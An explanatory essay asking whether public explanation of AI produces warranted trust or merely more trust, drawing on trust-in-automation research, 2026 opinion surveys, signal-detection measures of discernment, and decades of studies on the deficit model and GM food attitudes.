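# Will explaining how AI works produce warranted public trust or just more trust?

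## What warranted trust in AI means and why explanation is expected to produce it

Public explanation of artificial intelligence (AI) includes school lessons on how a chatbot produces text, the reasons given when a bank's software refuses a loan, error rates, and notices naming the company behind a system. Governments, companies and educators often assume that people who understand AI will trust it to the right degree. That assumption combines two hopes: that explanation will make people trust AI more, and that it will make them trust sound systems more than unsound ones. The two are easy to confuse because an explanation that raised trust in every system equally, including faulty ones, would look like a success to anyone who measured only how much people trust AI.

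### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system, person or institution when something is at stake. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, treats trust as one of several influences on reliance, along with workload and operators' confidence in their own skill. One operator may trust a controller but lack the time to engage it, while another may rely on a machine because they doubt they can do the job by hand. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether people rely on the system.

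Some philosophers hold that trust is the wrong word for what people do with objects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts Katherine Hawley's example of someone who counts on a friend to turn up with lunch. This is mere reliance, of the kind people also place in chairs and the weather, unless the friend has made a commitment, in which case failing to bring lunch is a betrayal. Research on automation uses trust in a wider sense, to mean willingness to depend on something, and that is enough for asking whether people depend on the right things. The philosophers' distinction still matters, because a scan-reading program makes no commitments but the company that sells it and the hospital that installs it do. Someone may have good reason to trust the program and little reason to trust the company.

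Trustworthiness is how far a system, person or institution deserves trust for a given purpose, whatever people think of it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill remarked that the sensible reply to "Do you trust fishmongers?" is "To do what?" She might trust a certain teacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, also tie trust in AI to a purpose. In their definition, a person trusts a model to keep a particular "contract", such as classifying correctly or not discriminating by race, and the model is trustworthy to that contract if it can keep it. The definition also requires risk, so people who already know the answer and would lose nothing if the model got it wrong are not trusting it, even if they say on a survey that they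 do.

### When trust is warranted

O'Neill would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. She calls more trust in general a "stupid aim". The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she compares them with parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than measles, and so exposed their own and other people's children to the disease. A general rise in trust would have helped the children but ruined more investors. In her view, people have to judge trustworthiness from evidence of competence, honesty and reliability, and people without expertise need that evidence in a form they can use.

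Lee and See gave engineers terms for the same aim. Their advice to designers begins: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They call trust calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. They also defined resolution, a property that gets less attention, as how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who feels much the same about a machine that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, even if their average trust is about right.

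Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If the system's actual performance changed and nothing else did, warranted trust would change too. Their example is a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good models and polished interfaces, so the interface is a rough sign of quality. But a user who trusts the model because of its interface would go on trusting it if someone broke the model and left the interface alone. If the model happens to be excellent, the user's trust is calibrated by luck and does no harm. It is still unwarranted, and it won't protect the user if the model gets worse.

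### Four things "explaining AI" can mean

People can be given four kinds of information about a program that reads chest scans for signs of cancer. A mechanism explanation describes how such programs work in general, which is that developers show a network many labelled scans and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. A single-answer explanation gives reasons for one output, perhaps by highlighting the patch of lung that most influenced this patient's result. Performance information covers how often the program is right, and ideally for which patients. Accountability information covers who built and controls the program, who checks it, and who is held responsible when it fails.

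Different kinds of explanation require very different things of the listener. Lee and See sorted the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose (roughly what it does, how it works and why it exists), and noted that people draw inferences from one to another. A mechanism explanation requires the listener to make a difficult inference from how the program works to how well it works. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an account of a model's reasoning yields warranted trust only when the user understands the true reasoning and already has some idea of what good reasoning on that task looks like. A small decision tree, a model that amounts to a short chain of yes-or-no questions, may be easy to read, but a layperson reading one built for a specialist's task doesn't know what good reasoning on that task would look like.

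Judging AI by its track record requires less understanding of how it works. Patients can choose a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses without knowing any medicine. But they have to trust that the test cases resemble the cases to come and that the score measures what they care about. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a test of general accuracy may be useless for checking whether a model treats racial groups equally. Few members of the public can rerun a test or audit its data, so to rely on performance information they usually also need accountability information, meaning some reason to believe whoever ran the test.

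### The assumption and its four links

The assumption that explanation produces warranted trust is a chain with four links:

1. Someone tells people about AI.
2. They understand it.
3. They get better at judging which systems and answers are reliable.
4. Their trust and reliance follow that judgement.

Lee and See wrote that appropriate trust and reliance depend on how well designers convey a machine's capabilities, which they can do by simplifying its algorithms or "revealing their operation more clearly". The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, as Jacovi and colleagues tabulate them, list "technical explainability" among the factors of transparency. This makes explainability part of deserving trust and leaves open whether it will affect anyone's trust, but it also encourages developers to make their systems explainable. Researchers in explainable AI often say simply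 that they want to increase users' trust. Jacovi and colleagues proposed instead that an explanation should make the system more trustworthy, raise trust in a trustworthy system, or raise distrust in an untrustworthy one, and that its designers should state which contract they have in mind.

There is a decent argument for assuming that explanation produces warranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that chooses between two labels no better than a coin toss, but whose errors follow a pattern. For example, a model might be right for 90% of one group of loan applicants and 10% of another group of the same size, or 50% overall. A loan officer who knows only the overall figure should ignore the model. One who learns the pattern can follow the model for the first group and do the opposite for the second, and will be right 90% of the time. The officer does better, even though the model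 hasn't improved, because they can now tell when the model is likely to be right. An explanation that gives users this ability does what its defenders hope for.

The officer in the example got exactly the fact that mattered, in a usable form. Most explanations of AI are vaguer, and familiarity with AI does not make up for that. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 US adults online, using quotas and weights to match the sample to the population. Of these, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked to mark twelve statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, respondents got 48% right on average. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but they averaged only 49%. Daily users were thus much more confident but hardly more knowledgeable, at least about what those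 statements tested. Lee and See give grounds for doubting the later step from judgement to behaviour, because time pressure and self-confidence also influence whether people act on a sound judgement of reliability.

### Two costly errors

Overreliance means accepting an AI's wrong answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites lawyers who filed a court brief containing six precedents that a language model had made up, and programmers who deploy generated code with security holes. People also relied too much on automation before chatbots. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

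Underreliance, which means rejecting an AI's right answers, makes less dramatic stories because nobody reports the diagnosis that an AI would have got right. It does more harm as AI improves. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI "doctors" propose and debate diagnoses and decide which tests are worth their price. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time. General physicians reached it 36% of the time with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without. On emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

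The comparison has limits. Park Jeong-min (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reported the objection that specialists or whole teams handle such cases in real hospitals, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that a simulation cannot establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with a Boston hospital to test this. But if the simulated results carry over, ignoring the system would mean 47 more missed diagnoses in every hundred of these hard cases where the patient's real alternative is a generalist.

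Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone poll that asked 1,397 US adults to suppose an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the tool alone, 81% wanted the tool and a human together, and 14% still wanted the human alone. Whether wanting both is a mistake depends on whether the human would catch the tool's errors or overrule its correct readings. The 14% are choosing the less accurate reader, which is underreliance unless they value something other than accuracy, such as having a person to hold responsible.

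### What people think of AI in 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) collected five surveys for the website Our World in Data, all with random samples, and all five found more negative than positive views. In June, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio of more than five to one is up from about two to one in 2021. Results vary considerably with the wording of the question. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55% said harm and 34% said good, compared with 44% and 38% a year earlier.

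AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that 84% of experts and 44% of US adults expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next twenty years. For schools, the figures are 61% and 24%. Opinion also varies widely between countries, with optimism very high in Indonesia and China and among the lowest in Japan. The gap between experts and the public may reflect public ignorance, which is how the deficit model explains public doubt, but people who work on AI may also have more to gain from it. A survey of general attitudes cannot separate these two explanations.

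Quinnipiac University's breakdown by how much people feel they know about AI is also inconclusive. Of those who claimed to know a great deal, 25% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, against 12% of those who claimed to know hardly anything. They were also more likely to be very concerned about AI, at 50% against 31%. Trust in the information and concern about the technology seem to rise together, which a single scale from hostile to favourable would not show. People rated their own knowledge, though, and the Rutgers quiz gives some reason to discount such ratings.

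Many people use AI even though they worry about it or distrust its information. In the Rutgers survey, half of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48% of those who used it daily. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports a similar mix of concern and use in Britain, where half the public uses AI every week. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 51% had used AI to research a topic and 20% had used it for medical advice, but only 21% thought its information was trustworthy at least most of the time.

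Even a public this wary can still overrely on AI. Suppose an assistant answers 90 questions in 100 correctly, and a sceptical user accepts only 60 of the answers. If the user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, 54 of those 60 will be right and 6 wrong. The user has underrelied on the assistant by rejecting 36 right answers and overrelied on it by accepting 6 wrong ones. Persuading the user to trust the assistant more would lead them to accept more right answers, but also more wrong ones. The user lacks discernment, the tendency to accept right answers more readily than wrong ones. Researchers can measure discernment (as d′) separately from the acceptance threshold (c), which is how readily a person accepts any answer at all.

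## How to tell better-placed trust from more trust

Suppose a city runs a course on how AI works, and its residents' average trust in AI rises from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale. Researchers have to compare what people trust with what deserves trust to find out whether the residents' trust is also better placed, and a trust questionnaire measures only what people trust.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

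The most widely used questionnaire of this kind, the Trust in Automation Scale, has twelve statements, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system". People rate each from 1 to 7, and the average is their trust score. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested whether scores change with how well a system works. They gave 270 US adults a short story about a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans or a medical diagnosis app. Half read a version in which the system performed well, and the other half read one in which it performed badly. Average trust in the medical app was 4.66 in the good version and 2.66 in the bad one, and the gaps for the other two systems were about 1.6 points.

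So the scale does measure something real. But the stories told readers whether the AI had performed well. In the bad version of the phone-plan story, for example, the assistant's top choice turned out to have poor reception and too little data. Outside an experiment, people seldom know this in advance, and explanation is supposed to help them work it out. The study also recorded only what people said they would do, since nobody used any of the systems. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, concludes that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgement.

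### Stated trust and actual reliance

Stated trust is also a poor guide to what people do. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people recruited online to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant saw data on 15 students and judged whether each was on track to graduate or at risk of dropping out. Every case came with an AI prediction, and the researchers had arranged beforehand for 4 of the 15 to be wrong. Half the participants also saw which details about the student supported the prediction. Independently of this, half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. At the end, everyone filled in a trust questionnaire.

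The correlation between stated trust and how often people agreed with the AI was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in stated trust account for only about 6% of the differences in agreement. Among participants who answered first, stated trust also had a correlation of 0.25 with how often they switched to the AI's answer when it contradicted theirs. People who felt they knew the subject well reported more trust in the AI but relied on it no more than others.

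One study with imaginary stakes doesn't settle how closely stated trust and behaviour are linked in general. The questionnaire may account for part of the weak correlation. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* points out that people find it hard to estimate their own trust precisely, and noisy scores weaken any correlation. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites conflicting earlier results, with one study finding a strong relationship between stated trust and behaviour and others finding that the two diverged. Still, researchers who have only a trust score can't assume that behaviour follows it.

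Stated trust and reliance can diverge for ordinary reasons. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students complained of AI's made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet relied on it heavily, partly because asking it was socially easier than asking a human expert. Stated trust may predict whether people check AI's output as well as whether they accept it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people with higher trust scores followed AI advice more and used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

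Watching behaviour solves only part of the problem, because people can agree with an AI exactly as often as it is right and still accept many of its errors. In the student-support experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time, participants agreed with it 73% of the time, and their final decisions were right 73% of the time. Since each case had only two possible answers, these averages imply that participants accepted about 82% of the AI's right predictions and about half of its wrong ones, so they caught its errors about as often as a coin toss would have.

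In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and raise the same objection to agreement rates. They also criticize the most common measure, the accuracy of people's final decisions, which 16 of the studies reported. Accuracy doesn't show whether people told good advice from bad or merely followed a good adviser. Thirteen studies measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance. Either measure alone can mislead, since people who reject all advice never overrely.

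### Discernment and threshold

Researchers can tell better-placed trust from more trust by measuring separately how often people accept the AI's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. If an explanation raises both rates, it has made people more accepting. If it raises the first without raising the second, or lowers the second without lowering the first, it has made them better at judging which answers to accept.

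Often both rates move, and then it takes a model to say how much of the change is judgement. The usual one is signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether a faint sight or sound is really there. Applied to AI, the theory assumes that every answer leaves the user with some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong answers look convincing and some right ones look odd. The user accepts any answer whose impression is above a certain threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study when language models decide to act, gives the standard formulas:

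d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on the bell curve with that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the average. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discernment, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions made by right and wrong answers. It is zero when people accept both at the same rate. The threshold, c, is negative when people accept answers readily and positive when they are reluctant.

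The simpler measure, H minus F, mixes up the two things the formulas are meant to separate. Imagine people who accept 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The gap is 34 points and d′ is 1. If they lower their threshold by one standard deviation and change nothing else, they will accept 98% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. The gap shrinks to 14 points, as if they had become worse judges, but d′ is still 1.

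The formulas assume that people's impressions of right answers vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones, which may not be true. They also fail if people accept all or none of either the right answers or the wrong ones, because z is then infinite. An experiment therefore needs a fair number of wrong answers as well as right ones.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. People decide correctly when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. Before any explanation, they accept 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Three education programmes then change their behaviour in different ways.

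| Invented figures | Baseline | Programme A | Programme B | Programme C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 | 60 | 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| H | 75% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| F | 50% | 75% | 20% | 35% |
| Discernment, d′ | 0.67 | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.64 |
| Threshold, c | −0.34 | −0.98 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 77 | 76 | 61 |
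| Total cost if accepting a wrong answer costs 5 and rejecting a right one costs 1 | 70 | 83 | 40 | 67 |

Under Programme A, people accept 87 answers instead of 70 but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Programme B more than doubles discernment, because people accept as many right answers as before and now reject most of the wrong ones. Programme C makes people warier of all answers, right or wrong. An evaluator who looked only at how many answers people accept would call A a success and B and C failures, since acceptance falls to 64 under B and 55 under C.

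Programme A nevertheless produces the most correct decisions, slightly more than B. The AI is right so often that the 12 extra right answers people accept outweigh the 5 extra wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would do better still, with 80 correct decisions. When an AI is mostly right, indiscriminate trust can improve results, so it can be reasonable to want more of it. But the gain depends on the AI staying accurate. If the AI were right only half the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, A would produce 57.5 correct decisions in 100, compared with 62.5 at baseline and 77.5 under B.

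*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with real advice. It applied the same formulas to ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. It included only cases where the AI contradicted the person's own judgement, so people got no credit for accepting what they already believed. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which indicate slight discernment and a strong reluctance to take advice. The AI was right in roughly three out of five of these disagreements, so people would have done better on average by always adopting its answer.

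What people needed differed between tasks, however. In one dataset, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, hardly better than chance. Berger and colleagues calculate that accepting more advice would have been enough to improve decisions considerably in this task. In another dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative and were slightly more accurate than the AI (88% against 84%). Their threshold was already close to neutral, and they could have gained much only by getting better at telling when the AI was right.

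### When errors are costly

Counting correct decisions treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which may be reasonable for film recommendations but not for drug doses. The last row of the invented table shows the total damage if accepting a wrong answer does five times as much damage as rejecting a right one. At baseline, people reject 20 right answers and accept 10 wrong ones, so the total is 20 plus 50, or 70. Under A it rises to 83, which is worse than the 80 that would result from rejecting everything the AI produced. Under B it falls to 40. C taught nobody to judge answers, but it still lowers the total slightly, to 67.

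A difference much smaller than fivefold changes the ranking. A loses its lead over B once accepting a wrong answer is about 1.1 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Above 2.4 times, A is worse than the baseline, and above 4 times, C becomes better than it. B is better than the baseline at every ratio, because it reduces one kind of error without increasing the other.

A change of threshold can therefore be useful, but how useful depends on the setting. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a paper on why people miss things in plain sight, notes that observers can set their threshold according to the payoffs for being right and wrong. Similarly, a sensible user would accept an AI's suggestion for dinner more readily than its suggestion for a child's medicine. A public campaign that raises or lowers trust in AI across all uses can't adjust in this way, because the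 same message reaches people choosing films and people choosing medicines.

All of these calculations require an answer key and an AI that is sometimes wrong. Researchers can arrange both. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. Researchers also need a comparison group. A chemist will have a high d′ on chemistry questions regardless of the explanation, so the effect of an explanation is the difference in d′ between people who received it and similar people who did not.

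### Trust in a whole technology

Much public explanation of AI concerns more than single answers. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes decision aids, whose users can judge each piece of advice, from systems such as self-driving cars, which people must trust or refuse as a whole. A citizen deciding whether hospitals or courts should use AI is in an even harder position than a passenger in a self-driving car, because the citizen has no list of right and wrong answers to accept or reject and often will never see the system's output.

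Even when people use a chatbot themselves, it can be hard to judge whether they were right to rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the usual measures of reliance assume every output is either correct or incorrect. But a chatbot's reply may be partly right, or it may be advice about a relationship, for which nobody has the correct answer. They suggest measuring outcomes instead, such as whether users achieved their goals, if necessary days or weeks later. That would help with people's own use of AI, but less with their attitudes to AI that others use on their behalf.

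There is also no correct level of trust in "AI" for a survey to compare with the public's answers, since the word covers everything from spam filters to programs that read scans. Even for a single program, trust and accuracy have no common unit. If a program reads scans correctly 93% of the time, no one can say whether a trust score of 4.2 out of 7 is too high or too low. Spillner and colleagues note that calibration is hard to assess for one system with constant trustworthiness, but that researchers can check whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one.

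That comparison is probably the best available substitute for an answer key. Researchers would choose several real systems whose reliability for some purpose they know from testing, then ask people which ones they would depend on or, better, observe which ones they use. H would be the share of reliable systems people accept, and F the share of unreliable ones. An explanation would succeed if it widened the gap between H and F, whatever its effect on average trust. The experiment by McGrath and colleagues is a small version of this test, except that its stories described how each system had performed. A fairer test would give people only what the public normally gets, such as a company's description, a news report or a published error rate.

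Even if people trust good systems more than bad ones, this doesn't prove their trust is warranted, because they may be judging by a famous name or a polished interface. Researchers can partly control for this by varying a system's performance while keeping its name and appearance the same. They also need to know which systems are reliable, and for many systems the public cares about, the companies that sell them hold the evidence.

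Another approach is to measure whether trust changes when the evidence changes. Warranted trust should fall after a system fails a competent audit and rise, or at least hold, after it passes one. A serious failure should also lower trust, though not by much if it is a rare exception in a long, good record. Researchers could study this around real audits and failures, where an explanation might prove useful by helping people respond more sensibly.

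But people may respond by trusting every AI system less. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on failures of AI in government, in areas such as benefits and law enforcement. People generalised more broadly from an AI's failure than from a human's. If a benefits agency's software wrongly cuts off payments, for example, people may doubt unrelated software at another agency. A failure can then work like programme C in the invented example.

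Some generalising from one AI failure to other systems is reasonable. Ibrahim and colleagues note that several organisations in healthcare or public safety may buy and deploy the same AI system, so a flaw found in one copy is a good reason to doubt the others. A fair test would therefore ask about at least three systems: the one that failed, one that shares its software, and an unrelated one with a good record. Trust should fall in the first two and barely change in the third. Researchers who ask only whether people trust AI less after a scandal can't tell whether the public has become more discerning or only more suspicious.

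## Scientific knowledge and public attitudes: surveys and genetically modified food

Researchers have studied for about forty years what happens when scientists explain new technologies to a doubtful public. Genetically modified (GM) food, made from organisms whose genes scientists have altered, is among the best-studied cases. It is simpler than AI in one respect, because experts largely agree about its safety. Lab Manager's *Understanding the Science Behind Genetically Modified Foods* reports that the great majority of scientists consider GM food safe, as do the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, but only about a third of consumers agree. Experts also largely agree about approved vaccines, so campaigners who raised acceptance of either could reasonably say they had brought the public closer to the truth.

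Nobody could say the same of a campaign that raised acceptance of AI, because there is no single verdict on AI for the public to share. AI can be far better than people at one task and slightly worse at a similar one, as the hotel and book reviews in Berger and colleagues' datasets showed. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an accurate opinion of a chatbot may soon be out of date.

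In signal detection terms, the older studies measured H, the share of sound things people accept, but hardly ever F, the share of unsound things they accept, because experts regarded all the approved foods as sound. So when acceptance rose, the studies usually couldn't show whether people had become better judges of food or just readier to eat whatever was on sale. They are more useful for studying whether people learn what experts tell them, and whether learning it changes what they think and buy.

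### The deficit model and its critics

The deficit model is the view that people doubt a technology because they lack knowledge about it, and that supplying facts will remove their doubt. Critics often trace the model to the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), known as the Bodmer report after the geneticist who chaired the group that wrote it.

Some passages are consistent with this criticism. The group warned that hostility or indifference to science weakened British industry. It blamed the public's demand for perfectly safe drugs and nuclear power stations largely on misunderstandings about risk. It also cited an American survey in which 90% of the people most interested in and knowledgeable about science thought its benefits had outweighed its harms, compared with 66% of the least interested and knowledgeable.

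Most of the argument, however, was about better decisions. The Royal Society group did not expect wider understanding to lead automatically to agreement or "right" answers. It observed that the people closest to science saw its limitations most clearly and also thought most highly of it. It also admitted that nobody knew whether people who understood science better used that understanding in their own decisions, and asked for research to find out.

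In *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, Nerlich (2017) found hardly any trace of the model in the Bodmer report. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who opposed the model, gave it its name in a draft paper for a workshop in May 1988. Wang, in *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication using Ludwik Fleck's theory*, instead reads the report as assuming that more knowledge would produce more positive attitudes. Some of the text supports each reading, though Nerlich's fits the report's main argument better. The difference matters in practice because an educator who wants better decisions can count a well-informed refusal as a success, while one who holds the deficit model has to count it as a failure.

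The critics had two main complaints. One was that facts often fail to change what people do. Wang cites research in which information about alcohol and cancer changed people's beliefs but not their drinking. The other was that the model blamed the public for problems that experts had helped to cause. In Wynne's best-known study, scientists advising Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident ignored what the farmers knew about their own land. Wynne also described a vicious circle in which scientists distrust the public because they think it is ignorant, the public distrusts them in return, and surveys recording the public's negative attitudes then reinforce the scientists' low opinion.

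By 2000 the criticism had reached Parliament. A House of Lords committee objected to treating the public as a passive recipient of expert knowledge and called for dialogue instead, as the Royal Society recalled in 2026. Many scientists still see ignorance as the problem. In a 2014 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, cited by Wang, 84% called the public's lack of scientific knowledge a major problem for science. They may be right, but it doesn't follow that ignorance is why people object to particular technologies.

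Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007) argue in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* ("PUS" stands for public understanding of science) that critics of the deficit model wrongly came to distrust surveys because researchers who assumed a deficit had used them. Someone can reject the deficit model and still want to know whether knowledge and attitudes are related. In *Science in society*, Sturgis and Allum (2004) used survey data to test ideas from both the model's proponents and its critics. They found that knowledge clearly mattered to attitudes, but that it interacted with other influences in ways that a simple deficit model leaves out.

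Bauer and colleagues also strongly criticised the early deficit research. An influential American definition of scientific literacy, proposed in 1983, included appreciating the good that science does. This definition makes a well-informed sceptic scientifically illiterate, and it links knowledge to approval whatever the public thinks. A test of AI literacy that gave marks for optimism about AI would have the same flaw.

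### What 193 national surveys found

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed the raw data from 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Each survey included questions about attitudes and a short quiz, which asked, for example, whether lasers work by focusing sound waves (they don't). For each survey, the researchers estimated how attitudes differed between high and low scorers of the same age, sex and level of education. Many surveys covered several technologies, so this produced 499 estimates, which they combined.

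The average correlation was 0.08. Someone whose quiz score is one standard deviation above average would have an attitude about 0.08 standard deviations more favourable than average. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that person would be at the 53rd percentile of approval rather than the 50th. For attitudes to science in general, the correlation was 0.14, which would put the same person at the 56th percentile.

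For GM food, the link between knowledge and attitudes almost disappeared when the quiz covered science in general. It partly returned when the quiz covered biology and genetics, with statements such as "ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified tomatoes do". The table shows the strength of the link for each combination, calculated by adding the model's coefficients.

| Attitude towards | General science quiz | Biology and genetics quiz |
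|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| GM food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

Allum and colleagues call the overall relationship "shallow but broad". It was broad in that only about a tenth of the variation between estimates lay between countries. It was also fairly robust, since the average fell only to 0.05 when they added 200 imaginary results of exactly zero to allow for surveys they might have missed. But a relationship this weak gives little reason to expect general science lessons to win the public over. The GM figures suggest that attitudes to a technology are more closely linked to knowledge of that technology than to general scientific knowledge, although even this link was only half as strong as the one between general knowledge and attitudes to science as a whole.

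The quizzes measured accuracy, since they mixed true and false statements and anyone who agreed with everything would have scored badly. The attitude questions mostly measured approval. For example, agreeing that science will fix environmental damage without people having to live very differently counted as favourable to environmental science. People who know a good deal about science might well reject that claim with good reason. The slightly negative figure for environmental science in the table could therefore reflect good judgement, even though it looks like hostility on a scale of approval.

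Such averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study in which knowledge was high among both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents of agricultural biotechnology. Bauer and colleagues conclude from research on attitudes that knowledge makes opinions on either side firmer and harder to change. If learning about GM food made supporters keener and opponents more hostile, the two effects would cancel and a survey would find no correlation.

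### Why knowledge can divide people

The best-known example of this is climate change. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, asked 1,540 US adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, take a science quiz and solve 14 mathematical word problems. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for science and −0.09 for mathematics. If people underestimated the risk because they could not follow the science, those with higher scores should have been more worried.

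People's values mattered far more. Those who favoured clear social ranks and little interference with individuals rated the risk 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated it 7.4. High scorers in the egalitarian group were a little more worried than low scorers (a correlation of 0.08), while high scorers in the other group were a little less worried (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the people who knew most. It also widened as scores rose when the researchers asked about nuclear power.

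Kahan and colleagues suggest that this is rational for each person but bad for everyone together. An Oklahoma City oil-refinery worker's views on the climate have no noticeable effect on the climate, but they may greatly affect how colleagues treat the worker. In their account, people who are good with science and numbers are better at finding evidence for their own group's view and explaining away the rest. The researchers offered this as a provisional interpretation that needed experimental support. The correlations with knowledge are also tiny. Most of the gap between the groups was also present among low scorers, so knowledge at most widened it slightly.

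Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, tested whether the pattern held for other subjects, using data on six issues from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of the US population. Americans were already divided by politics, religion or both on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, and the division was wider among people with more education or higher quiz scores. Division over GM food and nanotechnology was not wider among these people. The climate result is the least secure, because only 141 people had answered all the necessary questions.

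So controversy alone does not make knowledge divisive. GM food was controversial, but in the US a person's view of it was not a sign of being conservative or religious. The Royal Society reports that the British public is now "very polarised" about the benefits and risks of AI, but the evidence on GM food suggests that explanation can still work. The danger is greater if opinions about AI become a mark of membership in a political party or religious group, because people would then have a reason to use what they learn to defend their side.

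Drummond and Fischhoff also consider the simpler explanation that education gives people confidence as well as knowledge, and that confident people take more extreme positions. This would account for earlier findings that polarisation is also greater among people who merely believe they know a lot about science. Confidence without knowledge also appears in attitudes to GM food. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, surveyed adults in the US, France and Germany. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they scored on a science quiz and the better they thought they understood the subject. The researchers found the same for gene therapy but not for climate change.

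People who think they already understand a subject are unlikely to seek out an explanation of it. This is also a problem for explaining AI, although in the Rutgers survey the overconfident people were daily users of AI, not its opponents. A science quiz may still be unfair to some opponents of GM food. Someone who objects to seed patents or to the power of large agricultural companies could know those subjects very well and fail a test on genes. The quiz measures knowledge of the science, which is only part of what people judge when they oppose the technology.

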